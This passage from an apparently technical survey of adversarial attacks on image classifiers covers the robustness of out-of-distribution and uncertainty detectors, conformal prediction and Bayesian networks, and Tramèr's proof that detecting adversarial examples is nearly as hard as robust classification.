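where $\lambda$ is 0.05, and $S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of held-out ordinary images exceed. Suppose $S_{95}$ is 0.6. An image with a median of 0.9 and a deviation of 0.01 gets 0.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.4. If its deviation is 0.1, it gets 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.05. An image with a median of 0.5 keeps the score 0.5 however stable it is. Stoica and colleagues added this restriction because some OOD images have scores that are low but very stable.

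Under this formula, the final score exceeds $S_{95}$ exactly when the median does, which the paper does not discuss. A system that uses $S_{95}$ as its threshold therefore makes the same decisions as one that uses the median alone, and the spread has no effect. On CIFAR-100, ROSS and the plain median do have almost the same miss rates, at 69.48% and 69.45%. On CIFAR-10 the rates are 45.8% and 53.8%, a difference that can only arise if the threshold in that test was above $S_{95}$.

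The amount of noise determines how much performance on unaltered images ROSS gives up for robustness. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 with GEN, a score based on a generalised form of entropy, when only OOD images are attacked:

| Noise | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
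| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

ROSS raises the AUROC of GEN at 8/255 from 0.035 to 0.543, a large relative improvement, but the new AUROC is still close to chance and the miss rate is 88%. The best version of ROSS, which uses a score based on the distance to the decision boundary, reaches 0.588. ATD reaches 0.862 with the same budget and the same side attacked, although on a different mix of OOD sets. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, every version of ROSS is below chance.

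Stoica and colleagues attribute the robustness of ROSS partly to its being "gradient-free". This is true of how the detector works, since it adds random noise and never computes a gradient. It does not stop an attacker from computing one. If the copy with noise $n_k$ has the median score, then

$$S(x) = b(x+n_k), \qquad \nabla S(x) = \nabla b(x+n_k)$$

so the median has a usable gradient whenever the original score does. The attacker does not know which noise the detector will draw, but can average the gradient over many random draws. This is the same technique that attackers used against the odds test and the dropout detector.

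The main results for ROSS do not include such an attack. They use 40 steps of PGD against the original score $b$, without noise, and ROSS then scores the resulting images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ROSS's noise has a standard deviation of about 25/255, three times the largest budget, so it may mask a change optimised for the noise-free image. An attack that takes the noise into account would look for changes that still work when the noise is added.

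In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues tested an attack that averages over five noisy copies, on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. It was weaker than the attack on the original score, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher and the miss rate about 7 points lower. They cite earlier work that found no advantage in averaging unless the noise is much larger, and report that attacks without access to gradients also failed within the usual budget.

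This result is weak evidence of robustness. An attacker who knows about ROSS can always fall back on the simpler attack, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong. This particular attack was badly optimised, probably because five copies give a noisy estimate of the gradient and the term $\lambda/M$ changes very steeply when the deviation is small. Carlini and Wagner overcame a similar problem with the dropout detector by leaving the uncertainty score out of the loss. The corresponding attack on ROSS would ignore the deviation, average the gradient of $b$ over many noisy copies, and stop once the median is safely above $S_{95}$.

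## Attacks designed to change uncertainty estimates

An attacker can change how confident a network appears without changing its answers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of the possible harm. Raising the uncertainty of a tumour scan makes a doctor spend time on results that were fine. Lowering the uncertainty of a crowd count made in bad light leads police to trust a number that is too low.

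Write $U(x)$ for the uncertainty estimate. An overconfidence attack minimises $U(x+\delta)$ within the perturbation budget, and an underconfidence attack maximises it. If $U$ is the entropy, the attack on a wrong prediction is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} H\big(p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Photograph B, the bus labelled "cat", had logits of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 and an entropy of 1.05. An attacker who raises the cat logit to 3 lowers the entropy to 0.48 without changing the label. This attack moves the image away from the decision boundary instead of across it, which usually takes a smaller change to the image than an attack on the label.

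To do the most damage without touching accuracy, the attacker makes errors confident and correct answers doubtful:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} c(x)\,U(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_i Z_i(x+\delta)=\arg\max_i Z_i(x)$$

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model is most sure will repay. A rival who wants to bankrupt the lender could attack the model's labels, but the lender might notice the drop in accuracy. Changing only the model's confidence would leave its accuracy the same.

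### Ten predictions that keep their labels

Suppose a network labels ten images, eight of them correctly, and the system sends the two least confident predictions to a person. The attacker swaps the confidence scores of the two errors with those of the two most confident correct predictions.

| Image | Label | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 2 | right | 0.95 | 0.58 |
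| 3 to 8 | right | 0.92 down to 0.70 | unchanged |
| 9 | wrong | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Before the attack, the person receives images 9 and 10, and all eight accepted predictions are right. After the attack, the person receives images 1 and 2, and two of the eight accepted predictions are wrong. This 25% error rate is worse than the 20% the system would have had if it had accepted every prediction. Accuracy over all ten images is 80% both times, and the average confidence is also unchanged.

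Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over every possible coverage, so lower is better. In the example, the AURC rises from 3.1% to 48.6%.

### Reversing the ranking on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on confidence estimation (ACE) computes the gradient of the network's confidence in its predicted label. It then takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in every pixel, to lower that confidence if the label is right and raise it if the label is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, ACE halves $\epsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times.

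Two reference points help in reading the results. If the error rate is $r$, a random ranking has an expected AURC of $r$. The worst ranking puts every error first, so the selective risk is 1 up to a coverage of $r$ and $r/c$ at any larger coverage $c$, which gives

$$r + \int_r^1 \frac{r}{c}\,dc = r(1-\ln r)$$

The table compares these values with the AURC that Galil and El-Yaniv measured on five ImageNet networks. The confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, the attack is white-box, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

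| Network | Unattacked | $\epsilon$ = 0.0005 | $\epsilon$ = 0.005 | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 24.0% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 55.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 28.2% | 63.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 6.7% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 22.9% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 8.1% | 36.2% | 57.2% | 26.5% | 61.7% |

Accuracy did not change in any of these tests. Even at the smaller budget, every network's confidence was a worse guide to which predictions were correct than a random ranking. At the larger budget, almost all of the 20% of EfficientNetB0's predictions with the highest confidence were wrong.

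The smaller budget is about an eighth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered image in that format would round the change away. An attack with this budget therefore threatens only systems that accept unrounded pixel values. The larger budget is 1.3 brightness steps, far below the usual 8 steps (8/255).

To use ACE, an attacker must also know which predictions are wrong, and often doesn't. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using a more accurate model in place of the true labels. The lender's rival doesn't need the labels, because it can raise the confidence of every approval and lower that of every refusal. The attacker doesn't need the network's parameters either. When the attack used gradients from ten other ResNet50 networks and a budget of 0.05, the AURC of all five target networks was again worse than random, at 30% to 46%.

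More elaborate uncertainty estimates helped only a little. At a budget of 0.0005, an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks had an AURC of 13.4%, half that of a single network. At a budget of 0.005, the ensemble's AURC was 51.1%, only slightly better than a single network's.

Dropout uncertainty did no better under attack. Galil and El-Yaniv directly attacked the entropy over 30 dropout passes of MobileNetV2, which gave an AURC of 58.8%. When they ignored dropout and attacked the ordinary softmax probability, the AURC was 62.3%. Carlini and Wagner had likewise evaded the dropout detector without including its uncertainty score in their loss.

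SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output trained to decide which predictions to accept, failed in the same way. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG16 backbone, an attack with a budget of 0.005 raised its selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, from 0.67% to 8.29%. That is higher than the network's 6.46% error rate over all images.

These figures probably understate the danger. In one dropout test, raising the budget from 0.005 to 0.05 lowered the AURC from 62.4% to 44.5%. Since a larger budget cannot weaken the best possible attack, the single step must have overshot. Galil and El-Yaniv expect an attack with many small steps to do better.

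They also tested an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training. At a budget of 0.0005, the AURC was 14.5%, compared with 29.2% without AdvProp, but at 0.005 it was 57.0%, slightly worse than without it. AdvProp is mainly meant to raise accuracy on ordinary images, so this is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. Training on attacks against confidence might work better. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) found only one earlier work that proposed such defences. One of that work's two methods trains the network on images altered to make its confidence as wrong as possible, and the other rescales the confidence scores afterwards.

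### Making the predictions agree

Ledda and colleagues studied overconfidence attacks on models that make several predictions per image. The obvious approach is to minimise the variance of those predictions. They also tried a simpler one, the stabilising attack, which takes the class $c$ with the highest average probability and makes it more probable still:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} -\ln \bar p_c(x+\delta)$$

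This attack only strengthens the class that is already ahead, so it keeps the predicted label without an extra constraint and doesn't need the true label. It lowers every common uncertainty estimate. If $\bar p_c$ reaches 0.99, the entropy of the average is small, and the disagreement $I$ cannot exceed that entropy. The variance of the individual probabilities for $c$ cannot exceed 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Minimising the variance alone has a weaker effect, because networks that all output equal probabilities for every class have zero variance but the highest possible entropy.

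They tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet networks, using 150 steps of PGD and L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Neither attack lowered accuracy, and the stabilising attack reduced uncertainty more than the other. At 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance to the order of $10^{-6}$ for a five-network ensemble and $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout.

The second test mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 OOD images from CIFAR-100 and altered only the OOD images. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain predictions mostly removed OOD images. As the attack budget grew, the system began to reject CIFAR-10 images first. Networks trained with dropout resisted best, while the stabilising attack at 8/255 made the other methods that combine several predictions fail completely.

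Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than single networks. These results are compatible because Galil and El-Yaniv compared an ensemble with one of its members, while Ledda and colleagues compared it with dropout. The variances alone are also weak evidence of how well a detector works, because that depends on how attacked images rank against ordinary ones.

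They also attacked deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which makes a single prediction. DUQ labels an image by the nearest learned class centre in feature space and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. Moving an image towards the wrong centre changes the label and lowers the uncertainty in the same step, so the attacker never has to trade one goal for the other. Small changes to OOD images quickly degraded the uncertainty estimate, but larger changes did not reduce the accuracy of the accepted predictions to zero.

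The last case is segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. Uncertainty is naturally high along the edges of objects, where the label changes, and attacking by minimising the variance left most of this uncertainty in place. Ledda and colleagues removed it by pushing every pixel towards the most common label, usually "background". In the examples they show, with a budget of 2/255, the uncertainty dropped across the image. But this attack does change the output, because it removes the object from the segmentation map along with its uncertain edges.

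### The claim that Bayesian models resist attack

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. This distribution, the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, gives more weight to settings that fit the training data $D$, and the network's prediction is an average over it. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that under idealised conditions this averaging leaves an attacker with no gradient to follow:

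$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big] = 0$$

where $L$ is the loss. The proof has three steps.

1. Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A large enough network, fully trained on unlimited data, has zero loss everywhere on this surface. Its loss therefore does not change along the surface, and any gradient must point straight off it.
2. For every network with such a gradient, another network exists that gives the same outputs on the surface and has the opposite gradient.
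3. The two networks fit the data equally well. If the prior distribution over weights does not favour either, they have equal posterior weight and their gradients cancel.

A simple example shows how the cancellation works and how little it guarantees. Suppose an image has two pixels and the second, $x_2$, is zero in all the training data. Two networks fit the data equally well, and their logits for "cat" over "dog" are $4+10x_2$ and $4-10x_2$. At $x_2=0$ both give "cat" a probability of 0.98, and their gradients cancel exactly. At $x_2=0.1$ the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.953, and the gradients no longer cancel. An attacker who starts with a small random step, as PGD often does, can then follow the gradient. At $x_2=1$ the average probability of "cat" is 0.501. Averaging has preserved the label but has not stopped the underconfidence attack, which has raised the entropy from 0.09 to 0.69,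 the maximum for two classes.

In practice, most of the theorem's conditions do not hold:

| Condition | In practice |
|---|---|
| Unlimited data and zero loss on all of it | Carbone and colleagues' own networks got about 5% of MNIST test digits wrong |
| Unlimited network size | Their largest MNIST network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units |
| The exact posterior | Engineers use approximations, such as variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution |
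| An average over the whole posterior | A system averages a limited number of sampled networks |
| A starting image on the data surface | OOD images lie off it |
| An attacker who follows the gradient of the loss | The attacker can target entropy instead, or search without gradients |

Carbone and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits but still expect averaging to give considerable protection. As evidence, they show that the average gradient shrinks as they sample more networks. But FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, which doesn't depend on its size. If a system averages the same 100 networks every time, an attacker with access to them can compute the exact gradient of that average and take a full-sized step, however small the gradient is.

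The follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), reports that Bayesian networks also resisted gradient-free attacks substantially better than ordinary networks did. This is better evidence of robustness than the vanishing gradient, because gradient-free attacks do not rely on the gradient, but the attacks still targeted the predicted label rather than the uncertainty estimate.

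*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) cites *Attacking Bayes* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) as showing that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness. It describes the PGD+ attack from *Attacking Bayes* as a heuristic that alternates between steps against the average prediction and steps against the uncertainty.

Their own attack lets the attacker choose a target $G^*$ for the average prediction and minimises

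$$\|\bar p(x') - G^*\|_2^2$$

To raise the entropy of a ten-class network's predictions, the attacker sets every entry of the target $G^*$ to 0.1. The gradient is twice the product of two averages over the posterior, the gap $\bar p(x')-G^*$ and the gradient of $\bar p(x')$. Estimating both from the same sampled networks would correlate their errors and bias the result, so the attack draws a separate sample for each. A second version steers the whole predictive distribution towards a target, such as one that puts all the probability on a single class.

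One study tested attacks on a Bayesian network trained on MNIST with variational inference, using notMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J, as OOD data. Without an attack, the network's predictions had clearly higher entropy on the letters than on the digits. With an L2 budget of 0.5, raising the entropy on the digits made the network nearly useless as an OOD detector, and lowering the entropy on the letters nearly removed the difference between the two sets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget allows a change of about 4.6/255 per pixel when spread evenly over the image.

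Raising entropy was easier than lowering it. This fits the two-pixel example, in which moving away from the training data in either direction increases disagreement among the sampled networks. To lower the entropy of a letter, the attacker has to find a direction that makes the networks agree.

The network in this test had two hidden layers of only ten units each, far from the theorem's ideal conditions, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. It does show that an approximate Bayesian network can lose its ability to detect OOD images under a modest attack. The theorem covers neither practical networks nor attacks of this kind, so a claim that a Bayesian model resists attacks on its uncertainty needs to be tested on that model.

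Arce and colleagues also describe a case in which the attacker has little to gain. In Bayesian linear regression, the variance of a prediction is

$$x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x + \sigma^2$$

where $\Lambda^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance of the coefficients and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data. The attacker controls $x$ but not $\sigma^2$, and the first term shrinks as the training set grows. They expected such attacks to have little effect on a model trained on 700 points, so they generated a dataset of only ten points to study them. But an estimate that hardly depends on the input is also of little use for flagging unusual inputs.

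### Ordinary attacks that lower uncertainty in CLIP

Uncertainty can also fall under attacks that don't target it. CLIP is a widely used model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", and it can handle classes for which it had no labelled training images. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (first released in December 2025), Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with a perturbation budget of 1/255. They used PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack, all aimed only at the label.

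On most of the datasets, both accuracy and entropy fell. Average accuracy dropped from 64.5% to 3.5% under PGD and to 0.5% under AutoAttack, although another table in the paper gives 5.6% for AutoAttack. Neither attack was adapted to an entropy detector, yet on most datasets they made the attacked images look more trustworthy than the originals, a side effect that Smith and Gal had described in much smaller networks. An attacker may therefore be able to get past an entropy detector on CLIP without knowing that it exists.

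Lu and colleagues propose a form of adversarial training to correct this. It treats CLIP's similarity scores as amounts of evidence for each class and trains the model to assign about the same evidence to an attacked image as to the original. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 30.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell to 54.2%. Unlike in the original model, uncertainty did not drop under attack. The attacks tested were designed to change the predicted label, so the results do not show whether the uncertainty estimates would withstand an attack that targets them directly.

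### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. An engineer takes $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on and gives each the score $1-p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the true label $y$. For sets that contain the true label at least 90% of the time, the engineer sets $q$ to the $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is at most $q$.

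The guarantee requires the $n$ images and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. With 99 calibration images, the new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or its probabilities are meaningless.

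An attacker alters the new image and leaves the calibration images alone. The altered image's score no longer has an equal chance of taking each rank, because the attacker has pushed it towards the top. Suppose $q$ is 0.7, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3:

| True cat | Cat | Dog | Horse | Network's label | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, original | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | cat | cat |
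| Image 1, attack on the label | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | dog | dog |
| Image 1, underconfidence attack | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | cat | cat, dog, horse |
| Image 2, original | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | dog | dog, cat |
| Image 2, overconfidence attack | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | dog | dog |

The attack on the label leaves only one label in the prediction set, and it is wrong. A user would read this as a confident answer. If the attacker can do this to every image, coverage (how often the set contains the true label) falls from 90% to zero. The underconfidence attack keeps the true label in the set but makes the set useless. The overconfidence attack on image 2 removes the true label from the set without changing the network's answer.

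Suppose a conformal prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. With three classes, the top label always has a probability of at least one third, so it stays in the set. An attack that preserves the top label therefore cannot reduce coverage below the network's accuracy. With four or more classes, the attacker can try to push every label below 0.3 and leave the set empty. Certified versions of conformal prediction restore a guarantee by bounding how far an attacker can move the score.

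## A proof that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Each attack so far defeated a particular detector, and a designer can always propose a new one. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed how to turn any detector that resists changes of size $\epsilon$ into a classifier that resists changes of size $\epsilon/2$ without flagging any inputs. Progress on robust classifiers has been slow, so if a detector's test results imply a classifier far better than any known one, the tests probably missed a strong attack.

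Tramèr illustrates this with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. Claim A is that a classifier labels 90% of images correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 4/255. Claim B is that a classifier that can also flag inputs either labels correctly or flags 90% of images under any such change of up to 8/255. Researchers would have doubted claim A immediately in 2022, when the best comparable classifier reached about 79%. Claim B is harder to judge, because many researchers assumed detection was easier. The theorem shows that the two claims are equivalent apart from computing time.

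### The theorem and its proof

Write $f$ for the network and its detector taken together. On each input, $f$ outputs either a label or a flag, written $\bot$. For an ordinary image $x$ with true label $y$, the risk is the error rate without an attack:

$$R(f) = \Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

A flag on an unaltered image counts as an error here, so a system cannot score well by flagging everything. The robust risk with detection adds the attacker:

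$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \Pr\big[f(x)\neq y,\ \text{ or } f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\} \text{ for some } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon\big]$$

where $d$ is the measure of distance. On an altered image, both the right label and a flag are acceptable. A classifier $g$ that cannot flag has to get the label right every time, so its robust risk is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(g) = \Pr\big[g(\hat x)\neq y \text{ for some } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon\big]$$

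Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk. The theorem states that from any $f$ one can build a classifier $g$ with

$$R(g)\le R(f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(g)\le R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f)$$

The classifier $g$ works as follows on an input $\hat x$:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat x$. If $f$ outputs a label, output the same label.
2. If $f$ flags $\hat x$, search for any input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that $f$ does not flag, and output the label of $x'$.
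3. If no such input exists, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat x$, and $g$ gives the wrong label. If the label came from step 1, then $f$ itself accepted $\hat x$ with a wrong label. If it came from step 2, then $f$ accepted $x'$ with a wrong label, and by the triangle inequality

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

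so $x'$ is a successful attack on $f$ within distance $\epsilon$. If $g$ reached step 3, then $f$ flags everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. That includes the unaltered image $x$, and flagging $x$ is an error too. Every image on which $g$ fails is therefore one on which $f$ fails. Without an attack, $g$ copies every label that $f$ outputs, so its risk is no higher.

Suppose inputs lie on a line and a cat is at 0. The system $f$ answers "cat" up to 1, flags everything from there to 4, and answers "dog" beyond 4, so it is robust on this cat at distance 4. If an attacker moves the cat to 2, $f$ flags it, and $g$ searches between 0 and 4 for an input that $f$ accepts. The only accepted inputs there are labeled "cat", so $g$ answers correctly. If the attacker moves the cat to 3, $g$ searches between 1 and 5 and may return "dog". The guarantee for $g$ therefore holds only up to distance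 2, half the distance at which $f$ is robust.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one. One flip can turn 000 into 010, which is still closest to 000, but two flips can turn it into 011, which is closest to 111. In Tramèr's comparison, ordinary images are the valid messages and the attacker supplies the noise.

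The theorem also implies that limits on classifiers apply to detectors. If no classifier with a given accuracy on ordinary images can get its robust risk below some level at distance $\epsilon$, no detector with that accuracy can do so at distance $2\epsilon$. (The paper prints $\epsilon/2$ here, but the theorem gives $2\epsilon$.) This argument covers known trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, but not proofs that a robust classifier takes too long to compute, since $g$ may be slow.

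### The converse

A classifier $g$ that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$. Given an input $\hat x$, the detector outputs $g$'s label for $\hat x$ if $g$ gives that label everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and flags $\hat x$ otherwise. Suppose the detector outputs a wrong label for some $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of a clean input $x$. The point halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so $g$ gives the wrong label there, which means $g$ is not robust on $x$.

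This direction reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The detector accepts and correctly labels an ordinary image only if $g$ is robust on it, so a classifier with 79% robust accuracy gives a detector that flags or mislabels 21% of ordinary images.

Tramèr states the converse for an arbitrary metric, but the proof requires a point halfway between two inputs, which some metrics lack. If distance is the number of changed pixels, no altered image lies within half a pixel of the original. Every classifier's robust accuracy at distance 0.5 therefore equals its ordinary accuracy, and the construction never flags any input, so it gives no protection against one-pixel changes. The L2 and L-infinity distances do not have this problem.

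### A plausibility check on published detectors

Most papers on detectors report separate error rates instead of the robust risk. Adding them gives an upper limit:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) \le \text{classification error} + \text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate}$$

Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector with a 5% classification error, at most 19% misses and at most 20% false alarms, under adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4. These rates sum to 44%, so the robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. The accuracy could be higher, because the sum may count one image several times. The theorem then implies that a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at distance 2 exists. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at that distance.

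He did the same for 14 detectors, two of them on two datasets each. For comparison he attacked adversarially trained classifiers at half the distance. These are nine of the 16 results:

| Dataset | Detector | Distance $\epsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ | Classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
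| CIFAR-10 | Kernel density and dropout | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generative classifier | L-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Odds test | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | PCA of the image | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Attribution analysis | L-infinity, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Weakest claim in the survey | L-infinity, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

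Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the ones Tramèr tested. He calls them far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of them, but the margins range from 2 to 74 points. The MNIST result in the first row cannot be right, because a change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often replace the digit with one from another class.

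Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated the reported detection rates as worst-case claims. Researchers had already broken several of these detectors in experiments.

Passing the check isn't evidence of robustness either. The odds test is one of the two detectors that passed, but logit matching evaded it almost every time.

### Whether classifiers have caught up

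An implied classifier that looked impossible in 2022 could look ordinary now if robust classification had advanced enough, but progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has been slow. In 2023, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues reported in *Two Heads are Better than One* that the best published robust accuracy was 66.6%. *Auto-ART* (2026) treats a 2023 model with 70.69% as the state of the art, though *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places a model from the same work fifth in the standard public ranking. The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have robust accuracies of 27% to 64%.

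The Mahalanobis result implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and the generative classifier's implies 80% at 13/255. A classifier's robust accuracy cannot be higher at those distances than at 8/255, so the 70.69% model falls at least nine points short of both. A higher-ranked model would have to beat it by about nine points at 8/255, and by more to offset any accuracy lost at the larger distances. Existing classifiers therefore very probably still fall short of the accuracy these two detectors imply.

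The worked example is less certain because the L2 comparison in *VanillaBench* uses a budget of 0.5, a quarter of the example's distance of 2, and a classifier trained for that distance might do much better than 10%. Any L-infinity change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an L2 size of at most 1.74, so a classifier's robust accuracy at L2 distance 2 cannot exceed its robust accuracy at 8/255. For the 70.69% model, this limit does not rule out 56%.

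### Why an impractical classifier still matters

Step 2 of the construction searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for one that the detector does not flag. If the detector is a neural network, this is a non-convex problem over thousands of pixel values. A gradient search may succeed but is not guaranteed to. So the theorem does not give engineers a usable classifier, and a defender could reply that a slow classifier may well be more robust than any fast one.

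Tramèr doubts that the construction's extra computation makes robustness easier to achieve. The construction needs no training data beyond the detector's own, and he argues that robustness is limited by data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the failures occur on new images. For one synthetic task, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that greater robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. The construction also uses its extra computation only after the input arrives, which presumably helps less than unlimited computation during training. He acknowledges that these points support his view but do not prove it.

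A later result shows that the premise does not hold for every task. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed tasks in which a defender who computes more after seeing the input withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the tasks are artificial, with many valid answers per input. Tramèr's argument about image classifiers therefore remains largely intact, but an unexpectedly strong detector is not in itself a contradiction. For certified detectors, whose guarantees do not depend on attacks failing, the published figures match his prediction to within about two points.

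### Attacks and defences outside the theorem

The proof depends on the triangle inequality, which fails when a change is measured by the area of the smallest square patch that contains it. Suppose an attacker alters a 5 × 5 block in the top left corner of a 32 × 32 image and then another in the bottom right. Each change measures 25 pixels, but the smallest patch containing both is the whole image, which is 1,024 pixels, and the inequality would allow at most 50. The theorem does hold if size is the number of changed pixels, which is a true metric, but that describes an attacker who can change pixels anywhere in the image rather than within a single patch.

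The theorem also assumes that the system is fixed before the attack. Palumbo and colleagues studied a defender who trains on the unlabelled test inputs, including altered ones, before labelling or rejecting them. They built on the construction in Tramèr's converse and proved that, where images of different classes are far enough apart, training on the test inputs and rejecting some of them can tolerate changes three times as large as training alone. In practice, the search for a suitable model may fail, so the guarantee may not hold.

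Palumbo and colleagues' working version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which they compare with the best classifier's 66.6% at the same distance. Tramèr's converse suggests a stricter comparison, since his 79% classifier at 4/255 already implies a slow detector with 79% at 8/255. The working version's advantage over that detector is that it can run.

Two of the four attack aims fall outside the definition of risk. Making the detector flag an altered ordinary image doesn't count as an error, because the definition allows flags on altered images. The definition also covers only attacks that start from an in-distribution image, so a low robust risk with detection doesn't show whether an animal classifier would accept an altered image of a bus.

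### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a result about how ReLU networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. The units in these networks output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

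Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $t$. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and return to it. There are only finitely many, so beyond some $t$ the line stays in a single region, where

$$Z_i(tx) = t\,(v_i\cdot x) + a_i$$

for fixed $v_i$ and $a_i$. The differences between logits then grow in proportion to $t$, and the largest softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction $x$, provided that no two classes have the same $v_i$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

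For two classes with a logit gap of $0.5t$, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5t}}$$

This gives a confidence of 62% at $t=1$, 92% at $t=5$ and 99.3% at $t=10$. Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only raises the $t$ needed to reach a given confidence. With a temperature of 1,000, the confidence reaches 99.3% at $t = 10{,}000$.

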